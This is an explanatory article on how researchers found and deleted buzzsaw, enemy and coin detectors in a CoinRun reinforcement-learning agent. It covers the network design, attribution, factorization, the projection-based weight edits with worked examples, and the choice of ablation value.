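# Deleting visual features from a CoinRun agent: what it shows about hazard and coin detectors

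## What is CoinRun, and how does the agent play it?

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game, in the style of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, that researchers at the AI company OpenAI built in 2018 to test reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries out actions, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In 2020, Jacob Hilton and four co-authors trained a neural network to play CoinRun and searched its inner layers for parts that respond to particular objects. They found what looked like detectors for buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and coins. They disabled the buzzsaw detector in one edit and the enemy detector in another, then counted each edited agent's deaths by cause. Each agent died mostly from the object whose detector they had disabled.

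Such an edit, called a deletion, changes the network's weights so that later layers no longer receive the signal of one chosen feature, and leaves the rest of the network alone. Deletion can test a label like "buzzsaw detector", which is only a hypothesis that a person formed by looking at pictures. If the label is right, an agent without its buzzsaw detector ought to run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before.

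### The game

The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level. A single coin lies at the far right, with platforms, walls, boxes and hazards in between. The character dies if it touches a stationary buzzsaw, an enemy pacing left and right, or the lava at the bottom of a chasm. Boxes are harmless, and the character can walk past them or stand on them.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun with a single reward, a fixed positive amount for collecting the coin. Death carries no penalty, but it ends the level, so the agent loses its chance to collect the coin. A level also ends after 1,000 time steps. Because no part of the reward refers to buzzsaws or enemies, the network learned anything it knows about them because hitting one prevents the agent from collecting the coin.

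Because the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, getting the coin and reaching the end are the same task. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin elsewhere, and their agent generally ignored it.

A program builds each level from a random number, the seed. It first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. There are 2³² possible seeds (about 4.3 billion), so an agent given a new seed for each attempt will almost never see the same level twice.

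Cobbe's group wanted this because agents are very good at memorising. They trained networks on fixed sets of levels and tested them on new ones. With 100 training levels, a network with a published design called IMPALA completed 99.4% of its training levels but only 66.6% of new ones. The success rate on new levels rose to 97.8% with 16,000 training levels and to 98.3% with an unlimited supply. Hilton and colleagues saw the same thing in their own smaller network. Two agents trained on 100 levels completed nearly all of those, but only 62% and 64% of new ones. One such agent's estimate of its own success rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that it had memorised how many steps were left. It appeared to do this by using irrelevant objects in the background.

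An agent that gets fresh levels can't use this shortcut, because the layout changes every time. The kinds of objects stay the same, so the network needs some way to recognize a buzzsaw wherever it appears. This need not work much like human sight, since the game has only a handful of drawings. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the network identifies each object by small pixel patterns that happen to distinguish it from the others.

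### What the agent receives and what it can do

At every time step, the network receives one 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on the character. It has no memory, so it chooses each action based only on that image.

A single still frame does not show whether a character in mid-air is rising or falling, which the agent needs to know to jump well. Cobbe and colleagues considered feeding the network several successive frames, giving it a memory, or drawing the velocity into the picture. All three worked, and the last gave the fastest learning. The game paints two small squares into the top left corner of every frame. The left square shows horizontal speed, from black (full speed left) to white (full speed right), and the right square shows vertical speed, from black (down) to white (up). The squares also make memory unnecessary, which suited Hilton's group because a network without memory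 can be studied one frame at a time.

The squares show only the character's own motion. The network has to rely on an enemy's appearance in the frame to detect its direction, including the white trail in every enemy drawing.

The agent fails about one level in 200, sometimes because it has no memory. Several of the failures that Hilton and colleagues analyzed happened because something disappeared from view. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the character was in the air. With the buzzsaw hidden, the agent steered too far to the right, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared, it was too late to avoid it.

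The agent chooses among nine actions, six of which have an effect: left, right, up, down and the two upward diagonals. Left and right also work in mid-air, though more weakly. Up prepares a jump, which happens at the next action that does not include up. Down cancels the jump if it comes immediately after up, and also makes the character step down from a box. The other three actions do nothing. Two of them are left over from adapting the software to other games, which explains why *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives CoinRun seven distinct actions.

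### The network

The network has five convolutional layers followed by three dense ones. Pooling steps between some of the layers each halve the height and width of the picture by merging every two-by-two block of numbers into one.

| Layer | Operation | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | 7×7 convolution, then pooling | 16 channels |
| 2a | 5×5 convolution | 32 channels |
| 2b | 5×5 convolution, then pooling | 32 channels |
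| 3a | 5×5 convolution, then pooling | 32 channels |
| 4a | 5×5 convolution, then pooling | 32 channels |
| Dense 1 | every unit reads all inputs | 256 numbers |
| Dense 2 | every unit reads all inputs | 512 numbers |
| Dense 3 | every unit reads all inputs | 1 value, 9 action scores |

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the results. The total is large where the image matches the filter's pattern and small elsewhere. The totals for all positions form a new map, called a channel, which shows roughly where the pattern occurs. Layer 1a has 16 filters, so it produces 16 channels. Each filter in layer 2a covers a five-by-five patch of all 16 channels at once, so it can respond to combinations of the simpler patterns that layer 1a detects. After every layer except the final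 one, the network sets negative numbers to zero, so the activations (the numbers in the maps) are never negative.

Layer 2b, the third convolutional layer, matters for the deletions because Hilton and colleagues found the object detectors there. Each position in this layer has 32 numbers, one per channel. From here on, a feature is a direction in that 32-dimensional space, which means a weighted mixture of channels that someone claims detects something. A feature may be little more than a single channel. The filter sizes imply that each position in layer 2b draws on a patch of 24 by 24 pixels from the original frame. That is more than a third of the frame's width, so the patch can hold a whole buzzsaw and some of what surrounds it.

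Each unit in the dense layers takes every number from the previous layer as input, with a separate weight for each, so it can combine information from different parts of the frame. The outputs of these layers are no longer arranged as maps.

Nine of the last layer's ten outputs are scores, one for each action. The network converts these scores into probabilities, called the policy. The agent draws each action at random according to these probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. Hilton and colleagues found that an unlucky draw often contributed to a failure.

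The tenth number is the value function, an estimate of future reward in which later reward counts for less. The discount here is 0.999 per time step. If T is the number of steps until the agent reaches the coin, and reaching it counts as 1, the value function estimates the average of

0.999^T

over the ways the level might go, with zero for every attempt that ends without the coin. Cobbe and colleagues put the time that an optimal agent needs for a level at between 50 and 500 steps. A coin that the agent is certain to reach is thus worth about 0.95 from 50 steps away and about 0.61 from 500. It is convenient to read the value function as the chance of success, and mostly harmless, but a low value can also mean that the coin is still a long way off.

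Hilton's group trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that uses the value function to improve the policy. When an action turns out better than the value function predicted, PPO makes that action more likely in similar situations, and when it turns out worse, less likely. PPO also limits how much each update can change the policy. After training, the network still produces a value estimate, but the agent chooses its actions using only the policy.

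The policy and the value function share every layer except the last. Both are computed from the same 512 numbers, so deleting a feature in layer 2b can affect both. But their final weights differ, so a feature could affect one output much more than the other. This matters because Hilton and colleagues chose their detectors mainly by their effect on the value function, whereas deaths in the game depend on the policy.

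The agent trained for around 2 billion time steps, roughly eight times as many as in the main 2018 experiments. OpenAI's figures put the average level at about 100 steps, so the agent would have played around 20 million levels.

Hilton and colleagues also designed the network to be easier to interpret. They started from the IMPALA design, cut it from 12 convolutional layers to five, added dense layers, and removed the skip connections, so information has to pass through every layer in turn. The smaller network needed larger batches of experience to play as well as before. Using fewer convolutional layers seemed to matter most. It gathered the object detectors into layer 2b, instead of leaving them spread over several layers and mixed with features that are harder to understand. This makes the agent a favourable case for deletion, because in a deeper network with skip connections, a signal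 removed at one layer would have more ways to reach later layers.

### Two versions of the game

All of this concerns the original CoinRun, whose code Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues have archived. A second version came out in December 2019 as the first game in OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark*, a collection of 16 games with randomly generated levels. Much of the later work uses that version. Hilton helped create the collection but used the original game for the deletion experiments.

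The two versions look much alike. Both put the coin at the far right and have saws, pacing enemies and chasms. But the Procgen version does not paint the velocity into the frame, and Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) write in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the game "significantly more difficult". Their standard agents have no memory or earlier frames to make up for the missing velocity. The Procgen games also share a set of 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games.

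Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on the Procgen version, with a reward of 10 for a coin that always lay next to a wall at the right-hand end. Agents trained this way never see velocity squares, so their internal features may differ from those of Hilton's agent even where the behaviour is similar. Moving Hilton's agent into the Procgen game removes the two velocity squares it relied on throughout training. If someone moves the coin at the same time, either change could cause an odd response inside the network.

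## How were the detectors for buzzsaws, enemies and coins found?

Training doesn't assign meanings to the 32 channels of layer 2b, so Hilton and colleagues had to work out afterwards what the channels respond to, a task known as feature visualization. The standard method failed on this network, so they used real game frames instead. They used an algorithm to find the few directions in channel space that mattered most to the value function, then named each direction after the objects in the frames that activated it most strongly.

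### Optimised images

The standard method builds an image from random noise. The researcher picks a neuron, computes how its activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises the activation. Repeating this many times produces an image that activates the neuron strongly. The method works well on GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) shows GoogLeNet neurons that seem to detect floppy ears, dog snouts and fur. On the CoinRun network, the same procedure gave featureless clouds of colour, except in the first layer, where the images looked comparable to those from GoogLeNet.

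Hilton and colleagues tried several ways to improve the pictures, but none helped noticeably. They shifted the image at random between steps, by more or fewer pixels, to favour patterns that survive small movements. The pictures tended to have pure colours such as black, white and magenta towards the middle, so they penalised strong activations in the first layer. This shrank the patch of pure colour but did not otherwise help. They replaced the single neuron with a mixture of channels, and also tried matching the activations produced by a real reference image. They also retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated drawings, added noise to the training images, and briefly tried adversarial training, which feeds a network images altered to fool it.

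Hilton and colleagues blame the small pixel patterns that the network seems to use to tell objects apart. These shortcuts work on images from the game. But an optimised image can be any combination of 12,288 numbers (three for each pixel), and almost none of those combinations resembles a frame. On such images, a pixel shortcut can respond to anything. This explanation is plausible, but the random drawings should have made shortcuts harder to use, and they did not help. Hilton and colleagues answer that simple shortcuts would still have been enough to solve the modified game.

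Researchers who studied agents playing Atari games had run into similar trouble. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) reported mixed results on the submarine game *Seaquest*. An image optimised for one type of agent seemed to contain submarines and the seabed, but the researchers could not interpret the images for another type. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) reported that standard methods produced images far from any valid game state, even with all the usual constraints. Rupprecht and colleagues trained a second network on 10,000 frames to generate game-like images, and searching only among those exposed a flaw in a *Seaquest* agent. Images optimised for any of its actions often showed the submarine low on oxygen, although going up is the only sensible action in that state. When they watched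 the agent play, it mostly died of suffocation.

Restricting the search to realistic images may not be enough, though. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft about a different CoinRun agent, one with a memory, describes optimising whole stretches of play through a learned simulator of the game. Most single neurons in the agent's memory were still hard to interpret. Mixtures of neurons looked more meaningful, but the draft has only a placeholder for what they respond to.

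### Patches from real frames

Hilton and colleagues switched to dataset examples, which are patches of frames from actual play. They let the agent play, saved a few thousand frames at long intervals, and ran them through the network. For each feature, they found the frames and positions where it responded most strongly and displayed the patches at those positions. They limited how many examples could come from the same position to get variety. Such and colleagues had already used similar patches to check a neuron in a *Seaquest* agent that seemed to track the submarine, and the patches did show submarines.

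A real patch also contains whatever usually appears near the thing that activates the feature, so a person can easily name the feature after the wrong object. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used optimised images instead for this reason. Hilton has also warned that the examples that activate a feature most strongly can misrepresent what it usually does.

Objects in CoinRun need not line up with single channels, so the researchers first grouped the channels with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). This method takes a large table M without negative numbers and looks for two smaller ones, also without negative numbers, whose product comes close to it:

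M ≈ W × H

M has one row for each position in each frame and one column for each of the 32 channels. Each row of H is a direction, a list of 32 weights. W records how much of each direction is present at each position. Because no number is negative, directions cannot cancel each other out. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that, in practice, this makes them easier to interpret. M does not record where in the frame a row came from, so a buzzsaw on the left counts the same as one on the right.

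That earlier work computed a new set of groups for every image and advised against reusing them, but Hilton and colleagues computed one set for thousands of frames. Deletion needs a single set because a weight edit changes how the agent processes every frame it receives, so the direction removed must represent the same thing in all of them.

The factorization produced 16 directions, which the researchers labeled by hand. Most of the labels refer to scenery (walls, steps, the ends of platforms, and the edges of boxes or the screen). One direction responded to coins and one to the agent or an enemy moving right. Two had buzzsaws in their examples and were labeled "buzzsaw obstacle" and "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". None of the labels mentions an enemy moving left, although the detector for left-moving enemies was one of the two that the researchers later deleted.

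A single feature can also detect unrelated things in different parts of the frame, since the character is always in the centre and the velocity squares are always in the top left. To catch this, Hilton and colleagues made a second kind of picture. For each position, it showed the frame with the strongest response there. For the coin direction, the left half of the picture was mostly blank, because coins never appear in the left half of a frame. But the direction also responded strongly in the top left corner when the horizontal velocity square was white (full speed right), which the label "coin" doesn't cover.

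### Dividing the value function among the activations

A direction can respond strongly to something that doesn't affect the agent's chances of success. Hilton and colleagues therefore used a form of attribution to measure how much each activation in layer 2b contributed to the value function.

A(x) denotes the activations of layer 2b on a frame x, and F denotes the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a value, so the value of the frame is V(x) = F(A(x)). The obvious measure of an activation's contribution to the value, the activation multiplied by its gradient, can be badly wrong when the value stops responding beyond a certain point. The gradient is the rate at which the value changes when the activation increases slightly, so it can be zero past that point even if the activation raised the value a great deal before reaching it.

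Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to fix this. The method starts from a baseline, moves in a straight line to the actual activations, and averages the gradient along the way. Hilton and colleagues used zero activation as the baseline, which gives

attribution(x) = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

α runs from 0 (every activation off) to 1 (every activation at its actual strength), and ⊙ multiplies each activation by its own average gradient. The result has one number for each channel at each position, and these numbers add up to V(x) − F(0).

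An invented case with two channels shows the difference. Suppose the value is

F(c, s) = 0.90 + 0.08 × min(c, 1) − 0.05 × s

where c is the activation of a coin channel and s that of a buzzsaw channel. The coin channel stops mattering once it passes 1, the same kind of flattening that Sundararajan and colleagues use in their own example. Take a frame with c = 2 and s = 1. Its value is 0.93, which is 0.03 above the baseline of 0.90.

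| Method | Coin channel | Buzzsaw channel | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation × gradient | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.08 | −0.05 | +0.03 |

The curve is flat at c = 2, so the first method attributes nothing to the coin and gets the sign of the total wrong. Along the straight line, the gradient for the coin is 0.08 in the first half and zero in the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.04, by the activation of 2 gives 0.08. Hilton and colleagues averaged over ten points on the line, so their sums are approximate.

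Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, but switching off all of layer 2b in the CoinRun network gives a value of the same order as the average value during play. The attributions therefore describe how a frame differs from a fairly ordinary situation. Hilton and colleagues call a positive attribution "good news" and a negative one "bad news".

The division of credit also depends on some conventions. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods in advance, so the method still rests on assumptions. The choice of path matters when two inputs work together. If an output equals the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that equals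 1. A well-known alternative that averages over many paths gives each input half, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. The same problem arises for any buzzsaw signal that matters only in combination with other signals, such as the character's speed.

### From attributions to a handful of directions

Hilton and colleagues then applied NMF to the attributions instead of the activations. Attributions can be negative, which NMF does not allow, so they split each row into its positive and negative parts and stacked the two. In the invented example, the row (+0.08, −0.05) becomes (0.08, 0) and (0, 0.05). The same direction can then represent positive attributions in one place and negative attributions in another, because it records only which channels are involved. A variant of NMF that allows negative numbers in one of the two smaller tables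 would avoid the split. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) uses that variant to find features in language models.

With only four directions, the examples showed buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. The first four of the 16 activation-based directions had shown two lengths of wall, the left end of a platform, and a mixture of the velocity squares and the left edge of the screen.

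The difference arises because NMF finds the directions that reproduce the table with the smallest error. With only a few directions, it fits the largest and most common entries. In a table of activations, those can easily come from scenery, which fills every frame. For example, if a wall channel has an activation of 5 and each unit changes the value by 0.001, its attribution is 0.005. A buzzsaw channel with an activation of 1 and an effect of −0.05 per unit has an attribution of −0.05, which is ten times larger in magnitude even though the activation is five times smaller. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already recommended factorizing activations to see what a network detected, and attributions to see what caused its output. Here the output was the value function, so the method could still miss a signal that mainly affects the choice of action.

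Each direction is also almost one-hot, with nearly all its weight on a single channel. The buzzsaw detector is therefore roughly one of the 32 channels in layer 2b, and projecting it out of the network is nearly the same as removing that channel.

Attributions in a single frame were concentrated in very few places. In one frame that Hilton and colleagues chose as an illustration, ten combinations of position and direction accounted for more than 80% of the total, counting positive and negative amounts alike. This fits their idea that the network recognises objects by small arrangements of pixels. In the same frame, however, the buzzsaw direction had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. Their best guess is that this happens because some objects usually appear together, such as coins and the long walls at the end of a level, so the network can give one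 too much weight and correct for it with the other.

### Two hallucinations

Hilton and colleagues also looked for moments when the value function was wrong. They used a standard measure of how much better or worse an action turned out than the value function had predicted, and inspected the time steps with unusual scores. At two of those steps, a detector had responded to an object that was not there, which they call a hallucination.

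In one case, the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step when the coin detector responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall. The jump is about the right size for a coin coming into view, since discounting alone would produce it if a coin the agent was certain to reach were suddenly 20 steps away instead of 51.

In the other, the value fell from 94% to 85%, again for one time step. The buzzsaw detector responded to the character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. The frame also contained a real buzzsaw, but most of the drop came from the character. Most features in this frame also had large positive and negative attributions at once, and Hilton and colleagues have no good explanation for that.

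These errors give the labels some additional support, because the researchers found the frames through mistakes in the value function, not by selecting for a strong response from either detector. If a coin-like shape raises the value and a buzzsaw-like shape lowers it, the two labels are probably close to correct. The errors also suggest that the detectors respond to rough visual resemblance, as pixel shortcuts would. But there are only two errors, and the wall beside the yellow-brown shape may have contributed to the first. Neither lasted long enough to affect how the agent played, so they provide no evidence about whether the policy uses the detectors.

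### Interpretable features and varied levels

The method worked only on agents trained on many different game levels. Hilton and colleagues propose the "diversity hypothesis" that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data is varied enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, which layer 2b picks up. Its graphics and rules vary little, and the researchers found the layers before and after 2b much harder to interpret.

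To test this, the researchers trained two agents at each of seven training set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two of the researchers then rated each agent's eight main features without knowing how many levels it had trained on. They judged whether each feature consistently detected the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value made sense. For example, a feature that responded to background objects should not affect the value. The table gives the average and range of the four ratings (two agents, two raters) for each training set size.

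| Training levels | New levels completed (two agents) | Features rated interpretable, average | Range of the four ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 62%, 64% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67%, 68% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 75%, 73% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90%, 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 98%, 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99%, 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99%, 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

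Both measures rise strongly, and interpretability rises most steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 levels. However, the ratings are noisy. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 53% of the features interpretable and the other rated 9% interpretable. That single high rating is why the first average is above the next two.

Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that the raters could partly guess the number of levels, because the value function of an agent that had memorised them rose smoothly. The raters also stopped once the trend seemed clear, which Hilton and colleagues note could exaggerate it. They call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The criteria are also a problem, because the raters count background features as uninterpretable. An agent that memorises levels by their backgrounds will therefore score badly, so the rating partly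 measures memorisation directly.

Work on much simpler networks gives the hypothesis some indirect support. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained tiny networks to compress and reconstruct artificial data with 10,000 underlying features. The networks stored individual examples when the training set was small and represented some of the underlying features when it was large, with messy results in between. Two outside researchers reproduced the main pattern, and one of them, Adam Jermyn, found that the change came once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the training data, though this held less neatly in larger networks. A later note from Anthropic reports memorisation up to about 1,000 examples and general features above about 10,000. Those figures depend on the artificial data, so their similarity to the numbers of CoinRun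 levels means little.

The failed optimised images are harder to explain with the hypothesis. More varied drawings should have made the early layers easier to interpret, but retraining the agent on random drawings had no visible effect. Hilton and colleagues suggest that variety may matter only when the task requires the network to deal with it. An agent that can still find a buzzsaw from a few pixels does not need to learn anything more general about what buzzsaws look like.

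## How is a feature deleted from the network?

Deleting a feature changes the weights of layer 3a, the convolution after layer 2b, so that 3a stops picking up one chosen direction in layer 2b's output. Layer 2b itself doesn't change. If the buzzsaw feature is deleted, the detector in 2b still responds to buzzsaws, but the response doesn't reach any later layer. Nick Cammarata, one of Hilton's co-authors, developed the method, which needs only a little linear algebra.

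### Removing a direction from the weights

The feature's direction, v, is the list of 32 channel weights that came out of the factorized attributions. At each position, layer 2b produces a list of 32 activations, a. That list is the sum of a part that lies along v and a part at right angles to it. The part along v is

(v·a / ‖v‖²) v

Here v·a means multiplying each entry of v by the matching activation and adding up the results, and ‖v‖² is v·v. Subtracting this part from a gives the same result as multiplying a by the matrix

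P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every list as it is, and vvᵀ is the 32 by 32 table of all products of two entries of v. P turns v into zero and doesn't change any list at right angles to v. P is an orthogonal projection, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once.

A programmer could apply P to the activations every time the network runs, but Hilton and colleagues built it into the weights. The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, called the kernel. As *Visualizing Weights* describes it, the dimensions are horizontal position, vertical position, input channel and output channel. In layer 3a the kernel measures 5 × 5 × 32 × 32. It therefore holds 25 tables, one for each position in the five-by-five patch, and each table has a row for every input channel and a column for every output channel. If K_p is the table for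 position p, a_p the activations there, and b the layer's constant terms (its biases), then layer 3a computes

output = b + Σ K_pᵀ a_p

where the sum runs over the 25 positions. The edit replaces each K_p with PK_p. Because P is symmetric,

(PK_p)ᵀ a_p = K_pᵀ (P a_p)

The left side of the equation applies the edited weights to the ordinary activations, and the right side applies the original weights to activations without their v component. The two sides are equal, so editing the weights has the same effect as removing v from the layer's input at every position in every frame.

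The edit takes 25 small matrix multiplications and no retraining. The edited agent then runs like any other, using its new weights. Undoing the edit requires a copy of the old kernel, because P erases the 800 numbers (32 for each of the 25 positions) that determined how layer 3a responded to v.

The policy and the value function both depend on the output of layer 3a, so deleting a feature there removes it from both. The attributions covered only the value function, but deaths in the edited agent can show whether the policy also uses the detectors.

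### An example with three channels

Suppose layer 2b had only three channels, and the buzzsaw direction were v = (0.1, 1, 0), which is mostly the second channel with a little of the first. At some position the activations are a = (2, 5, 1). Then

v·a = 0.1 × 2 + 1 × 5 + 0 × 1 = 5.2

‖v‖² = 0.1² + 1² = 1.01

Pa = (2, 5, 1) − (5.2 / 1.01) × (0.1, 1, 0) ≈ (1.49, −0.15, 1)

The third channel keeps its activation because v gives it no weight. The second drops from 5 to slightly below zero, a value layer 2b itself can never produce because the network sets negative activations to zero. The first loses about a quarter of its activation, even though its weight in v is only a tenth of the second channel's. This happens because the second channel is so active here that the subtraction removes about 5.15 copies of v, and each copy has a weight of 0.1 on the first channel.

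Applying P to the weights instead of the activations gives the same result. Suppose one filter in layer 3a has the weights (0.3, −0.8, 0.5) at this position. With the original activations, its output is 0.6 − 4 + 0.5 = −2.9. Multiplying the weights by P changes them to about (0.38, −0.04, 0.5), and the output for the same activations becomes about 1.06. Applying the original weights to the projected activations (1.49, −0.15, 1) also gives about 1.06.

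If the bias and the other 24 positions contribute nothing, the network would have set this filter's −2.9 to zero before the edit, and after the edit the filter outputs 1.06. So deleting a feature can switch on a later channel that the feature used to suppress, as well as reduce activity in later layers. There is no simple way to predict from the edit what the agent will do instead.

### When the direction is a single channel

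If v were exactly (0, 1, 0), the result would be (2, 0, 1), with the first channel unchanged. In the real network, deleting a one-channel direction sets every kernel weight applied to that channel to zero. That is 5 × 5 × 32 = 800 of the kernel's 25,600 weights. The real directions are almost one-hot, so the actual edits are close to this.

When the deleted feature is a single channel, the edited network gives exactly the same action probabilities and value as the original in any frame where that channel is zero everywhere, because the 800 missing weights would have multiplied only zeros. Any change in the agent's behaviour therefore has to start in a frame where the channel was active. This is only roughly true for a mixed direction. In the three-channel example, a position with no activation in the main buzzsaw channel, (2, 0, 1), still becomes about (1.98, −0.20, 1).

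The guarantee covers frames where the detector is inactive, but the detector may be active in some frames without a buzzsaw. The edit applies everywhere in the frame and removes all of the direction's responses, including any that its label doesn't describe. For instance, deleting the coin direction would also remove its response to the white velocity square in the top left corner.

Researchers had removed mixed directions from image classifiers before. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes rotating the channels onto new axes and then setting one of the new coordinates to zero. Rotating back gives the same result as multiplying by P. The purpose was to compare real channels with random directions. Removing a real channel hurt particular classes more selectively than removing a random direction, but the difference in overall accuracy was small.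 This is some reason to expect that deleting a single channel can be meaningful, at least in image classifiers.

### The pooling step in between

Layer 3a's input is the output of layer 2b after L2 pooling. For each channel separately, L2 pooling squares the four activations in a two-by-two block, adds them and takes the square root. (Some versions average the squares, which only rescales the result.) The edit changes the kernel of layer 3a, so it removes v from the pooled activations.

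Removing a one-channel direction before pooling gives the same result as removing it after, because pooling never mixes channels. The order matters for any other direction. An example is v = (0.1, 1, 0) again, with a block in which one position has the activations (2, 0, 0), its neighbour has (0, 5, 0), and the other two have only zeros.

| Order | After the first step | Final result |
| --- | --- | --- |
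| Pool, then remove v | (2, 5, 0) | (1.49, −0.15, 0) |
| Remove v, then pool | (1.98, −0.20, 0) and (−0.50, 0.05, 0) | (2.04, 0.20, 0) |

Removing v first leaves the first channel almost intact because the two signals are still at separate positions, but squaring then turns the small negative numbers positive, so some of v comes back. Pooling first merges the two positions, and removing v then also removes part of the first channel because the second channel is strong.

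Hilton and colleagues name layer 2b as the source of their directions and list pooling as a separate step, but they do not say whether they factorized the activations from before or after pooling. Readers can check this in the released code. The difference should be small because the directions are close to single channels.

Where the deletion is made can matter much more in other networks. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) discusses language models, whose layers contain several attention heads working in parallel. A natural way to code "zero out one head" acts on the output after a later step has mixed all the heads together, so it doesn't isolate the intended head.

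### Why zero?

P sets the v component to zero, but another fixed value, such as the component's average, could be used instead. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) defines removing a direction as clamping it to a fixed value. A feature's activation can be split into its average over many inputs and its variation around that average, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does for attention heads. Setting the activation to zero removes both parts, while setting it to the average removes only the variation, which is the part that carries information about the current frame.

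If a feature is usually strongly active, setting it to zero may give the later layers a value they have never had to handle, and the damage may come from that unfamiliar input instead of the missing information. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) found a case of this in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*. They studied registers, which are slots that some image networks have in addition to the slots for parts of the image. In a network called DINOv3, setting the registers to zero cut accuracy on a classification task from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with their averages gave 62.1%, and swapping in the registers of other images gave 62.0%. The network needed ordinary values in the registers, but it hardly mattered which ones, so the zeroing result alone would have overstated how much the network depends on what the registers hold.

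Parodi and colleagues also used the average to replace the slot that summarises the whole image. This did as much harm as replacing it with zeros, and accuracy fell to 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The test can therefore distinguish a network that needs the information from one that only reacts badly to zeros.

Clamping a unit to zero sometimes does less damage than clamping it to its average. Morcos and colleagues found this and therefore used zero in all their experiments. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) reports that, on small image sets, the better choice depended on the layer and on how the network had been trained.

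The CoinRun detectors are probably on the safe side of this. A buzzsaw detector should be silent at most positions in most frames, so layer 3a receives zeros from it all the time. Its average is then close to zero as well. Suppose a one-channel detector has an activation of 5 at a buzzsaw and 0 everywhere else, and that buzzsaws take up 5% of positions. Its average is 0.25, and the possible replacements look like this:

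| Intervention | Signal at a buzzsaw | Signal elsewhere | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 0 | nothing |
| Zero (deletion) | 0 | 0 | kernel |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | kernel and biases |
| Value from another frame | usually 0, sometimes 5 | usually 0, sometimes 5 | activations, at every step |
| Buzzsaw not drawn | 0 | 0 | the image, and so all channels |

Replacing a feature's signal with its average can also be a permanent weight edit. It uses the same PK_p, then adds to the biases the contribution of a constant signal of average strength. For this detector, it seems the worse choice because it puts a faint buzzsaw signal at every position of every frame, including the many frames without a buzzsaw. Since layer 3a adds up 25 positions, a filter with equal weights across its patch would receive 25 × 0.25 = 6.25, more than it gets from one real detection. The edited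 agent might therefore start dodging in empty corridors.

Resampling replaces a feature's value with its value from an unrelated frame, which avoids unnatural values because every number comes from real play. *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, a 2024 paper, compares resampling with several other replacements, including the constant that harms the network's performance least. If performance still suffers with that constant, a poor choice of constant can't be the reason. In CoinRun, resampling would sometimes signal a buzzsaw that isn't there as well as miss real ones, so some deaths could come from unnecessary jumps. Resampling also needs extra code running at every time step, since no fixed set of weights can do it.

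A more exact comparison would replace the detector's activation with its value on the same frame redrawn without the buzzsaw. If the detector outputs zero when there is no buzzsaw, the result is the same as a deletion. So for a clean, one-channel detector, zero is close to the value a careful experimenter would choose. However, Hilton and colleagues report results only for zero, and didn't publish how often the two deleted detectors output zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), on language models, treats zero as an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with averages, which would take little extra work here too.

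### Hiding the object instead

The last row of the table, the invisible-buzzsaw control, changes the image instead of the network. The game stops drawing buzzsaws, but they still kill the agent. This removes every visual cue of the buzzsaw, including any that reach layer 3a through the other 31 channels. A deletion removes only one direction, so those channels can still respond to the buzzsaw.

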